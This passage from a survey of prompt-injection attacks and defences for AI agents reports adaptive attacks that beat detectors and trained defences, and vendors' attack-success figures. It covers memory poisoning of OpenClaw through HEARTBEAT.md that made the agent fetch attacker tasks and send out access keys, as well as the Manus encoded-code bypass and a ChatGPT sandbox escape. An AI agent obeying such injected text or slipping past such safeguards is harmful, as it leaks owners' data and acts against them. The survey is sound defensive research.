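Every attack followed the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. The team ran this cycle in four ways:

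- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internal calculations to find which changes to the text bring the desired output closer. The team found this unreliable for language and used it only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model gets five tries in a session, sees each response and its score, and has its own weights updated across many sessions.
- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrites the most promising texts and another rates them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per case.
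- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

The evolutionary search ran on 80 AgentDojo cases. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, it produced these results:

| Defence | Owner's tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
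| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence, which was far below its full budget. PIGuard was the most effective defence, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its owner's tasks as it did without a defence.

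The trained models did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2 per cent of the time, and the search raised that to 96 per cent. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case the team tried, usually by imitating instructions from the system. It also got a model protected by Data Sentinel to do the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy without being detected. An attacker who knew MELON's design could make the injection conditional, so that it had no effect in the second run. The two jailbreak defences failed at least 96 per cent of the time.

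Together, the human competitors beat every challenge, although most individual submissions failed. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted. In the Spotlighting challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it on four of the six models. That challenge used a single pair of tasks, so it is weak evidence that Spotlighting does harm, but it offers no sign of a reliable benefit.

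The GPT-5 Mini results are the clearest reason to distrust tests that use only fixed attacks. With no added defence, the fixed attack never worked on the model, but the adaptive search worked 75 per cent of the time. Spotlighting cut the adaptive search's success rate to 47 per cent, and PIGuard cut it to 49. The team expects a larger search budget to overcome these defences, but did not test this.

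These results do not measure how likely a real owner is to be attacked successfully. The search received the detectors' confidence scores, and the human competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an outsider may not be able to see. An automated attack also counted as a success even if the agent neglected the owner's task, which an owner might notice. The team left out designs such as CaMeL that fix the agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted, because most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against them. It is still hard to dispute the narrower conclusion that near-zero success rates on a fixed set of attacks are very weak evidence of security.

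### Detectors in 2026

Two research teams have since built detectors with adaptive attacks in mind. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) presents a small detector that reads both a page's code and a screenshot. Its main training set has 177,585 samples, about half of them harmless, from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms such as email and social media. The team also trained the detector on injections aimed at the detector itself. They then repeatedly had an attacking model search for text that got past the detector, and trained the detector on that text. This is close to the training that Nasr and colleagues recommend.

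The smaller version of WARD caught 99.6 per cent of attacks on pages from sites it had not seen in training. Judging by the reported accuracy, it wrongly flagged about 0.9 per cent of harmless pages. It caught every attack in four outside test sets, including WASP's, and raised false alarms on 0.26 per cent of the steps of a GPT-4o agent doing ordinary web tasks. An adaptive attacker with up to ten attempts per case got past one version of WARD in 3.1 per cent of cases and the other in 5.6 per cent. On a separate testing platform, with text tasks unlike WARD's training data, adaptive attacks succeeded about 3 per cent of the time.

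Those figures are impressive, but they come from WARD's own developers. The attacker in the ten-attempt test also had far fewer tries than the 800 queries Nasr and colleagues allowed, and it used the same method that had trained the detector. A competing detector, BrowseSafe, caught only 19 per cent of the attacks in Cao and colleagues' test set. A detector's score seems to depend heavily on whose data the testers use.

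Perplexity, which developed BrowseSafe, released a larger benchmark with two universities in October 2026. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of the injections came from live websites that Perplexity's browser agent had read. The two pages in a pair are identical except for the injection, so a detector can't score well by learning that attacked pages tend to be about certain topics. The new detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent of harmless pages when it read their HTML code, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 98 per cent of attacks. When it read simplified text versions or screenshots, it flagged between 5.8 and 7.4 per cent of harmless pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models prompted to act as detectors, flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of them.

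Even a false-positive rate of 1.35 per cent is high for an agent that reads all day. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, the detector would almost always catch it, but it would also flag 13 or 14 harmless pages, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. This problem doesn't show up in test sets with equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages.

Chen and colleagues then tested their detector against an attacker who revised each injection after seeing why it had failed. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks against an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector reduced attack success within eight attempts from 79 to 60 per cent, but within 64 attempts only from 94 to 84 per cent. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed on harmless pages from 98 to 91 per cent. Perplexity sells a browser that needs this kind of protection, so it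 had little reason to publish such a poor result if the detector could do better.

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had labelled that page an attack when asked. A product has to use that recognition to stop the model before it follows the injection.

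Manus, an agent that owners can connect to their Gmail, warned its owner about an attack only after running the attacker's code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs first sent Manus an email with hidden instructions. Manus began to follow them, but a safety mechanism stopped it, and it warned the owner. The researchers then disguised a harmless piece of code in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code on the server where it worked while trying to decode the email, and only then warned the owner. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

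### Attack rates in the developers' own reports

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic reported a test of its browser agent in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with new ones. In a test of the same model by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

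The figures of 1.4 and 63 per cent both describe Opus 4.5, and both tests allowed 100 attempts. They differ partly because Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the total number of attacks, while Gray Swan measured whether at least one attempt had worked. If an agent obeys the hundredth malicious email, having ignored the first 99 does not reduce the harm to its owner.

The success of attacks also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

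Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks against it succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, according to Anthropic's card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

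The same card gives an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and attackers do not choose at random. An absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, as OpenAI cautions about its own alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

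OpenAI uses a different attacker, an automated system called GPT-Red that it trained through self-play. In August 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks and that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* stresses that these figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

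GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 3.77 per cent in OpenAI's report and 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's, and both may be right, because the attackers, tasks, safeguards and number of attempts all differ. Even a single study can rank two models both ways. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed an injection it had recognised elsewhere on 19.7 per cent of pages, against 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. But an adaptive attacker that had to achieve its full goal succeeded on fewer tasks against Sonnet 5 (31 per cent) than against GPT-5.5 (65 per cent). The first measure counts partial obedience to a fixed text, while the second counts attacks that the adaptive attacker completed. A buyer comparing two products needs both tested by the same attacker, with the safeguards that the owner will have.

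### What a small failure rate adds up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If an agent resists 99 attacks in a hundred and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends it 200 malicious emails has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 per cent, of succeeding at least once.

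Real attempts are not independent, though. The published figures fall on both sides of the formula:

| Model and test | First attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5, BrowseSafe++ | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |
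| Kimi K2, BrowseSafe++ | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95% |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed when some targets are more vulnerable than others. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding against any agent in any situation. It could also mean that attacks always succeed in one situation in a hundred and never in the rest, in which case 200 attempts would achieve no more than one. Most tests probably fall somewhere in between, with attacks succeeding early in the easy cases. This would explain why Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better over 100 attempts than its first-attempt rate suggests.

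An estimate based on the first-attempt success rate understates the risk when the attacker learns from failures, though it can overstate the risk in other cases. In BrowseSafe++, the attacker first used an injection copied unchanged from the benchmark, then based each later attempt on what it had learned from the last failure. The hundredth attempt by such an attacker may be far more dangerous than the first.

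### The case for hardening an imperfect defence

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's later report on Opus 5. David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre, described earlier, said much the same that month. Opus 5's results, seven months later, are a real improvement, but attacks still succeeded 2 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, which is consistent with both statements.

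Partial protection is still useful, especially against attackers who target many agents at once. A malicious comment on a popular page might reach 10,000 agents once each. At Opus 4.8's first-attempt rate, 50 of them would obey it, and at Opus 5's rate, 20 would. The attacker would have few chances to adapt the text to any one agent. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

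Hardening also slows a persistent attacker. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts per task from about 10 to 17, and each extra failure gives a defender who monitors failed tool calls another chance to notice the attack. But an attacker who targets one owner can test attacks on a private copy of the same product, where the owner's defenders can't see the failures, and send only the version that works. The damage from such an attacker depends on what the agent is able to do once it follows the injected instructions.

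## Designing the agent so that a hijacked model can do little harm

Some developers assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, so they put the protection in ordinary software around it. That software controls which text the model reads, which tools it can call and where data may go. It applies fixed rules and doesn't follow instructions in the text, so an attacker can't use an injection to get an exception.

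### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the owner's requests and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them and carries out the tool calls.

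Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. It then asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary before showing the reply to the owner. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it can only produce text. The privileged model can delete the inbox, but it never reads the order because it sees only the variables' names.

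Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as categories of email, the controller can pass the answer to the privileged model after checking that it is on the list.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model could also write a message that persuades the owner to copy private data into an attacker's website.

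### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes another flaw that Willison had missed and proposes a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains the flaw with the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The owner asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

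In CaMeL, the privileged model turns this request into a program in a restricted version of the Python language. A simplified version might look like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
filename = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(filename)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
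```

The privileged model writes all five lines from the owner's request alone, before the agent opens the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. On the second and third lines, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores its answers.

The interpreter also attaches a label, called a capability, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the label records where the value came from and who may read it. The address's label shows that it came from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. In Willison's illustration, the agent may always read the owner's mail but may send mail only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the owner to approve the message.

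Suppose an attacker edits the meeting notes to add an instruction to forward the owner's inbox. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tools, and no line of the program accesses the inbox. Both CaMeL and Willison's original design stop this attack.

If the attacker instead replaces Bob's address with their own, Willison's original design fails. Sending the document is the correct step, but the agent sends it to the wrong person. CaMeL's policy check finds that the address came from the notes and isn't one the owner trusts, so the email doesn't go out unless the owner approves it.

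The attacker could also leave Bob's address alone and change the name of the document. A policy that checks only the recipient would let the agent send Bob the wrong file. A stricter policy could check whether Bob is allowed to read that file, but if he is, the email still goes out, because CaMeL can limit where data goes but can't verify that the notes are true.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The company that runs the privileged model sees the owner's request but not the notes, and the quarantined model's task is simpler, so that model could be small enough to run on the owner's device. But someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the DeepMind paper lists as an important limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through.

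### What CaMeL stops, and which tasks it loses

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own tests on AgentDojo. In one, the owner had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, which the attacker had changed. The DeepMind team considers such cases outside CaMeL's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the quotation contained the text that the benchmark checks for.

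Other researchers have since measured how much this security limits the agent's usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include these.

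Garby and colleagues separated the effect of the two-model design from that of the policies. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, using two different models. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks with one model and 71 per cent with the other. With the checks, it completed 37.5 per cent with either model. Across their completed attack runs, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 588 succeeded with them.

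On those figures, the policies reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped very few attacks. But they probably matter more than that suggests. In about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the owner's task, so the two-model design is usually enough without policies. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed. An adaptive attacker who knew that CaMeL had no policies would change the address or the amount in a payment the owner had already requested, instead of asking for extra actions.

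Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the owner's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the program can email it to someone, revealing that the balance is high. This is more a weakness in the guarantee than a ready-made attack, because the privileged model would have to write such a program, and an outsider's text isn't supposed to reach that model. Their own system has machine-checked proofs that its labels follow every value, and it completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with two of the three models they tried. It does this partly by letting the program declare in advance that it will trust certain data, such as a file of payment instructions. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by changing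 such a file.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's labels are an example of information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s for tracking where data comes from and where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to an agent called FIDES at Microsoft. Each piece of data has one label for trust and another for secrecy:

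| Label | Example | Can it influence an important action? | Who may receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | The owner's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Trusted, secret | A private note by the owner | Yes | People allowed to read it |
| Untrusted, public | A web page | No | Anyone |
| Untrusted, secret | A stranger's email to the owner | No | People allowed to read it |

When the agent combines two pieces of data $x$ and $y$ into $z$, the result takes the more restrictive label on each scale:

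$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

A summary of a private note and a web page is therefore both secret and untrusted. The secrecy label can also list the people who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

In FIDES, software checks two policies before the agent calls a tool. An important action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that influenced it was trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Developers can relax the first policy for some parts of an action. For example, the agent may send a colleague a summary of untrusted web pages, as long as the decision to send it and the choice of recipient came from trusted text.

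If an ordinary agent followed these policies, one email from a stranger would make its whole context untrusted and block every later payment. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables that the main model can't see, as in Willison's design. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses one step at a time. The main model can open a variable if it needs to, but its context then becomes untrusted and it loses access to the more powerful tools.

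Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies, 21 succeeded against FIDES without policies, and none succeeded against either agent with policies. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed varied widely:

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
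|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES regained much of the performance that the ordinary agent lost under the policies, except in travel. In travel, the policies rarely blocked the ordinary agent, while GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Better models should therefore reduce the loss, but they can't complete tasks that the policies forbid.

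### Counting the owner's interruptions

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same Microsoft team, argues that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. The ordinary agent in the table makes payments without asking anyone, whereas many real products require the owner to approve important actions. The team therefore counted how many tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action finished 24 per cent. Adding labels and policies raised this to 36 per cent, because the agent had to ask only when an action broke a policy. FIDES finished 50 per cent.

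The team's new agent, Prudentia, finished 59 per cent. Its main model knows the policies and can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the owner to vouch for a piece of text, such as an email listing ten jobs, instead of approving each action that follows. This saves effort, but an owner who vouches for the email without reading it closely may also approve a job that an attacker added to the list.

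Prudentia also blocked every attack on WASP, the web-agent benchmark described earlier, without asking for any approvals. Between 15 and 61 per cent of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia also completed more of the owner's tasks than the ordinary agent in nearly every test, because the injected text did not divert it from them. But the owner's tasks in WASP are only posting a comment and upvoting a post, and an agent can do both without reading anything that other users wrote.

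### Removing whole capabilities

One approach is to label each value and track the labels through a task. A cruder one is to take away one of the agent's powers for a whole session. Under Meta's Rule of Two, for example, an unsupervised agent should not combine all three of untrusted input, private data, and the power to act or communicate externally.

An email assistant normally has all three powers, and Meta suggests several ways to remove one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. It could work in a test environment with no real data. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which powers it has partway through a session, for example by browsing the open web first and then giving up all outside communication before it opens private files.

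The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to label any data, but an owner may approve a harmful action without reading the request. An agent that works in the background may have nobody available to approve anything. Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually supervise such agents, but an attacker might fool the supervisor too.

According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live web browsing, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads. A model fooled by an injection should then have few ways to send data out.

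In autumn 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point reported a way to escape the sandbox in which ChatGPT previews web pages during a conversation. The sandbox is a closed-off area for the page's code, which might be malicious. Code inside it can't read ChatGPT's stored data and needs the user's approval to contact other sites. ChatGPT also intercepted attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox's underlying permissions still allowed pop-ups. The researchers got around the interception by placing another frame inside the preview, and then opened a window outside the sandbox's rules.

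Check Point said that an attacker could use the flaw to steal data, show a fake login page or deliver malware, and that in the most dangerous version the window opened without a click. The attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT. TechRadar claimed in its headline that the attacker could access the victim's entire chat history, but its article mentions only sensitive data. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers, but a lockdown protects the owner only if its designers have found every way out of it.

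### Using the structure of the web page

A browser has information about each part of a page, including whether it is a link, a button or plain text, and which site's code it came from. An agent usually loses this information when it converts the page into text or a screenshot. Iqbal, whose figures on third-party content appeared earlier, built INTACT, a system that preserves it.

INTACT records who created or changed each element of a page and what that element can do. It then gives the model one element at a time, along with the owner's request and a log of the steps chosen so far. When the model is deciding what to do with a "Pay" button, its input doesn't include the text of an advertisement further down the page. Software outside the model also rejects any step that an element doesn't support. A heading that isn't part of a link or button can't cause a click, even if its text instructs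 the model to click. INTACT asks the owner before it acts on anything a third party created.

Iqbal planted attacks in copies of 1,091 real web pages. The attacks got past the planning stage 73.1 per cent of the time with an ordinary agent and 12.8 per cent with INTACT. Those that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the owner's consent. Showing the model one element at a time disrupted 3.7 per cent of tasks, a much smaller loss than CaMeL's, although the two tests used different tasks. It also slowed the agent down, but Iqbal thinks running several model calls in parallel could largely fix this.

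But INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server and code deliver, so it would treat a stranger's Reddit comment as Reddit's own content. It would still prevent the comment from influencing the agent's decisions about other elements, but it might let the agent act on a link in the comment without asking for consent. Iqbal also excludes attacks that span several pages, such as the one on Comet, which used a Reddit discussion, a Perplexity account page and Gmail.

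### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to planning before reading is that many useful tasks can't be planned that way. When an owner tells an agent to "deal with whatever is in my inbox", neither of them knows what the steps will be until the agent has read the mail.

Costa and colleagues checked how often the right sequence of actions in AgentDojo's tasks depends on what the agent reads. It did in only 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks, but in about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks. So the objection is weak for office and travel work but strong for banking and Slack. AgentDojo's tasks are short and well defined, whereas real owners may give vaguer instructions.

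Some tasks need only a little information from the untrusted text. Suppose the owner asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model can read the emails and answer yes or no, and the main model can use that answer without seeing them. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names, which go straight into the calendar entry, so an attacker could still create a false meeting.

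Another approach is to plan for everything the agent might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tries this with computer-use agents, which look at the screen and then click and type. The privileged model writes a program with many branches before it sees the screen. One branch might run if a login page appears, another if a cookie notice covers the page. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which condition holds. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

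On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, this design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. That is a good result for a model that plans without seeing the screen, but an owner would notice the drop in performance. The design also allowed a new kind of attack, branch steering, in which the attacker makes the agent choose the wrong branch of its own plan without giving it any instructions. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. If the plan includes dismissing such notices, the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

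Policies help little here because a click on the screen could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, whereas sending an email always means the same thing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) reports that, in tests on 101 tasks, branch steering succeeded 94.4 per cent of the time against ordinary computer-use agents and 89.5 per cent against agents with a plain two-model design. The paper's remedy, COBRA, sets limits in advance on what each branch may do and where it may lead. For instance, a branch for booking a flight might be allowed to open only certain airlines' sites.

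*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake for agents to write a new plan within seconds for every request. For example, an owner might ask the agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. A hastily written program may pick the wrong Bob, and if his email links to a document containing the booking details, the program may not have permission to open it.

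One proposal is to have a team of AI agents spend much more time designing, testing and attacking a reusable workflow, then put it in a shared store. A workflow for booking recommended accommodation might detect recommendations in incoming mail and show a "Book this Recommendation" button, but only for trusted booking sites. The owner would choose which recommendation to book. An injection that fooled the detector could at worst put a button in the wrong place. The model might still get the dates wrong without any attack.

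Geambasu and colleagues present the store as a vision that assumes AI agents can build workflows to this standard and enough people will reuse them to justify building them. Both assumptions are plausible for hotel bookings but less so for unusual requests. A workflow also becomes harder to secure as it covers more cases, and automated testing covers only the attacks that testers think of.

None of these replies makes it safe for an agent to do whatever a document tells it. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran this task on CaMeL without policy checks, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file with any of the tools. An attacker who changed the file could then control the agent, even though the model wrote the program before the agent read the file. *Design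 Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper quoted by Conffab, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. It recommends building agents for narrower jobs.

### False answers still reach the owner

All of these designs restrict the agent's actions but do much less to protect the owner from wrong answers. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the quarantined model to return an empty summary. FIDES will pass on that summary, because the email hasn't changed which tools the agent uses or who receives the data. The researchers counted no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but they excluded those that altered only the text of an answer. Some of the agent's answers in that test may therefore have been wrong, even though no attacker took control of its actions.

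Developers could require trusted data for answers as well as actions, but an agent under that rule couldn't tell its owner what a web page says. They could instead use labels to show the owner which parts of an answer came from an untrusted source, as Kolluri and colleagues suggest for approval requests. An owner comparing flights would then know that a fare came from an untrusted page, but would still have to check whether the fare was real and whether the agent had left out a cheaper one.

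## 2026: agents that run all day, install skills and remember what they read

Some researchers were narrowing what an agent could do, but OpenClaw, the most popular personal agent of early 2026, gave its model nearly every power at once. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people install on their own computers. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

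### An agent that wakes by itself

The owner of an OpenClaw agent connects it to a separate language model, such as Claude or GPT, and sends it requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. By default, the model can run any command on the owner's computer without asking.

The AI browsers of 2025 mostly waited for a request. OpenClaw also wakes every 30 minutes and works through a list of standing tasks. Its owner can add skills from ClawHub, a public registry where anyone with a GitHub account can publish. OpenClaw keeps its instructions and memory in ordinary text files, which the model both reads and rewrites. McCauley and colleagues and Walsh, in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, describe when the main files enter the model's context:

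| File | What it holds | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| HEARTBEAT.md | Standing tasks | Every 30 minutes and in each new chat |
| MEMORY.md | Facts and habits the agent has noted | In every session, including scheduled ones |
| USER.md | A profile of the owner | In every session, including scheduled ones |
| Daily memory files | Notes on recent conversations and tasks | When the owner starts a new session, or when the agent searches for something said earlier |

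Because of these files, a malicious page can affect the agent long after the session ends. In most 2025 attacks, the attacker's text left the model's context when the session closed. If OpenClaw copies an attacker's text into MEMORY.md, it comes back in the next session, and the model reads it as part of its own notes.

Memory also weakens safeguards that work one session at a time, such as Meta's Rule of Two. An agent might browse the open web on Monday with no access to private data, then open the owner's tax files on Tuesday. Each session looks acceptable on its own, but on Tuesday the agent may still be following instructions it read on Monday.

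### A web page that changed the agent's standing orders

In 2023, one of Greshake's mock assistants stored an injection in its notes and followed it again after a reset. Researchers call this memory poisoning. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated something similar on OpenClaw in February 2026.

They asked the agent to summarise a web page they had prepared. Text on the page imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to set off the model's own reasoning, and the model responded by downloading and running the attacker's script. The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md telling the agent to check the attacker's server for new tasks and carry them out. From then on, the agent checked every 30 minutes. For one of those tasks, it sent out the owner's access keys for other services, which OpenClaw stored unencrypted.

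OpenClaw used spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, for only some sources, and the team found the markers easy to imitate. McCauley and colleagues say the deeper fault is that the agent can edit files that serve as its instructions. They recommend a barrier that the agent can't bypass, requiring the owner to approve any change to the agent's skills, tools or standing instructions.

MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, included this demonstration in an investigation of four OpenClaw cases. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without assigning them trust levels or expiry dates. Without a record of where each item came from, the agent can't later tell a stranger's claim from something its owner said.

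### Blocked attacks that left traces

In April 2026, Patrick Walsh of the security company IronCore Labs tried to reproduce the published attacks and failed. He sent emails containing about a dozen known types of injection to an inbox that OpenClaw summarised every hour. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI said resisted 99.8 per cent of attacks in its tests, and OpenClaw's developers had fixed many of the flaws from January and February. The agent warned the owner that several messages looked like injection attempts and did not follow their instructions. Walsh noticed that the demonstrations he copied either used older or open models or did not name the model, which is true of HiddenLayer's.

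But the agent's daily memory files recorded the content of the attacks and left out the agent's own warnings. One attack was recorded as a reminder to move important work mail to the attacker's address. OpenClaw dropped the untrusted label when it wrote the summary, whereas a system that tracks labels, such as Microsoft's FIDES, would treat a summary of untrusted text as untrusted too.

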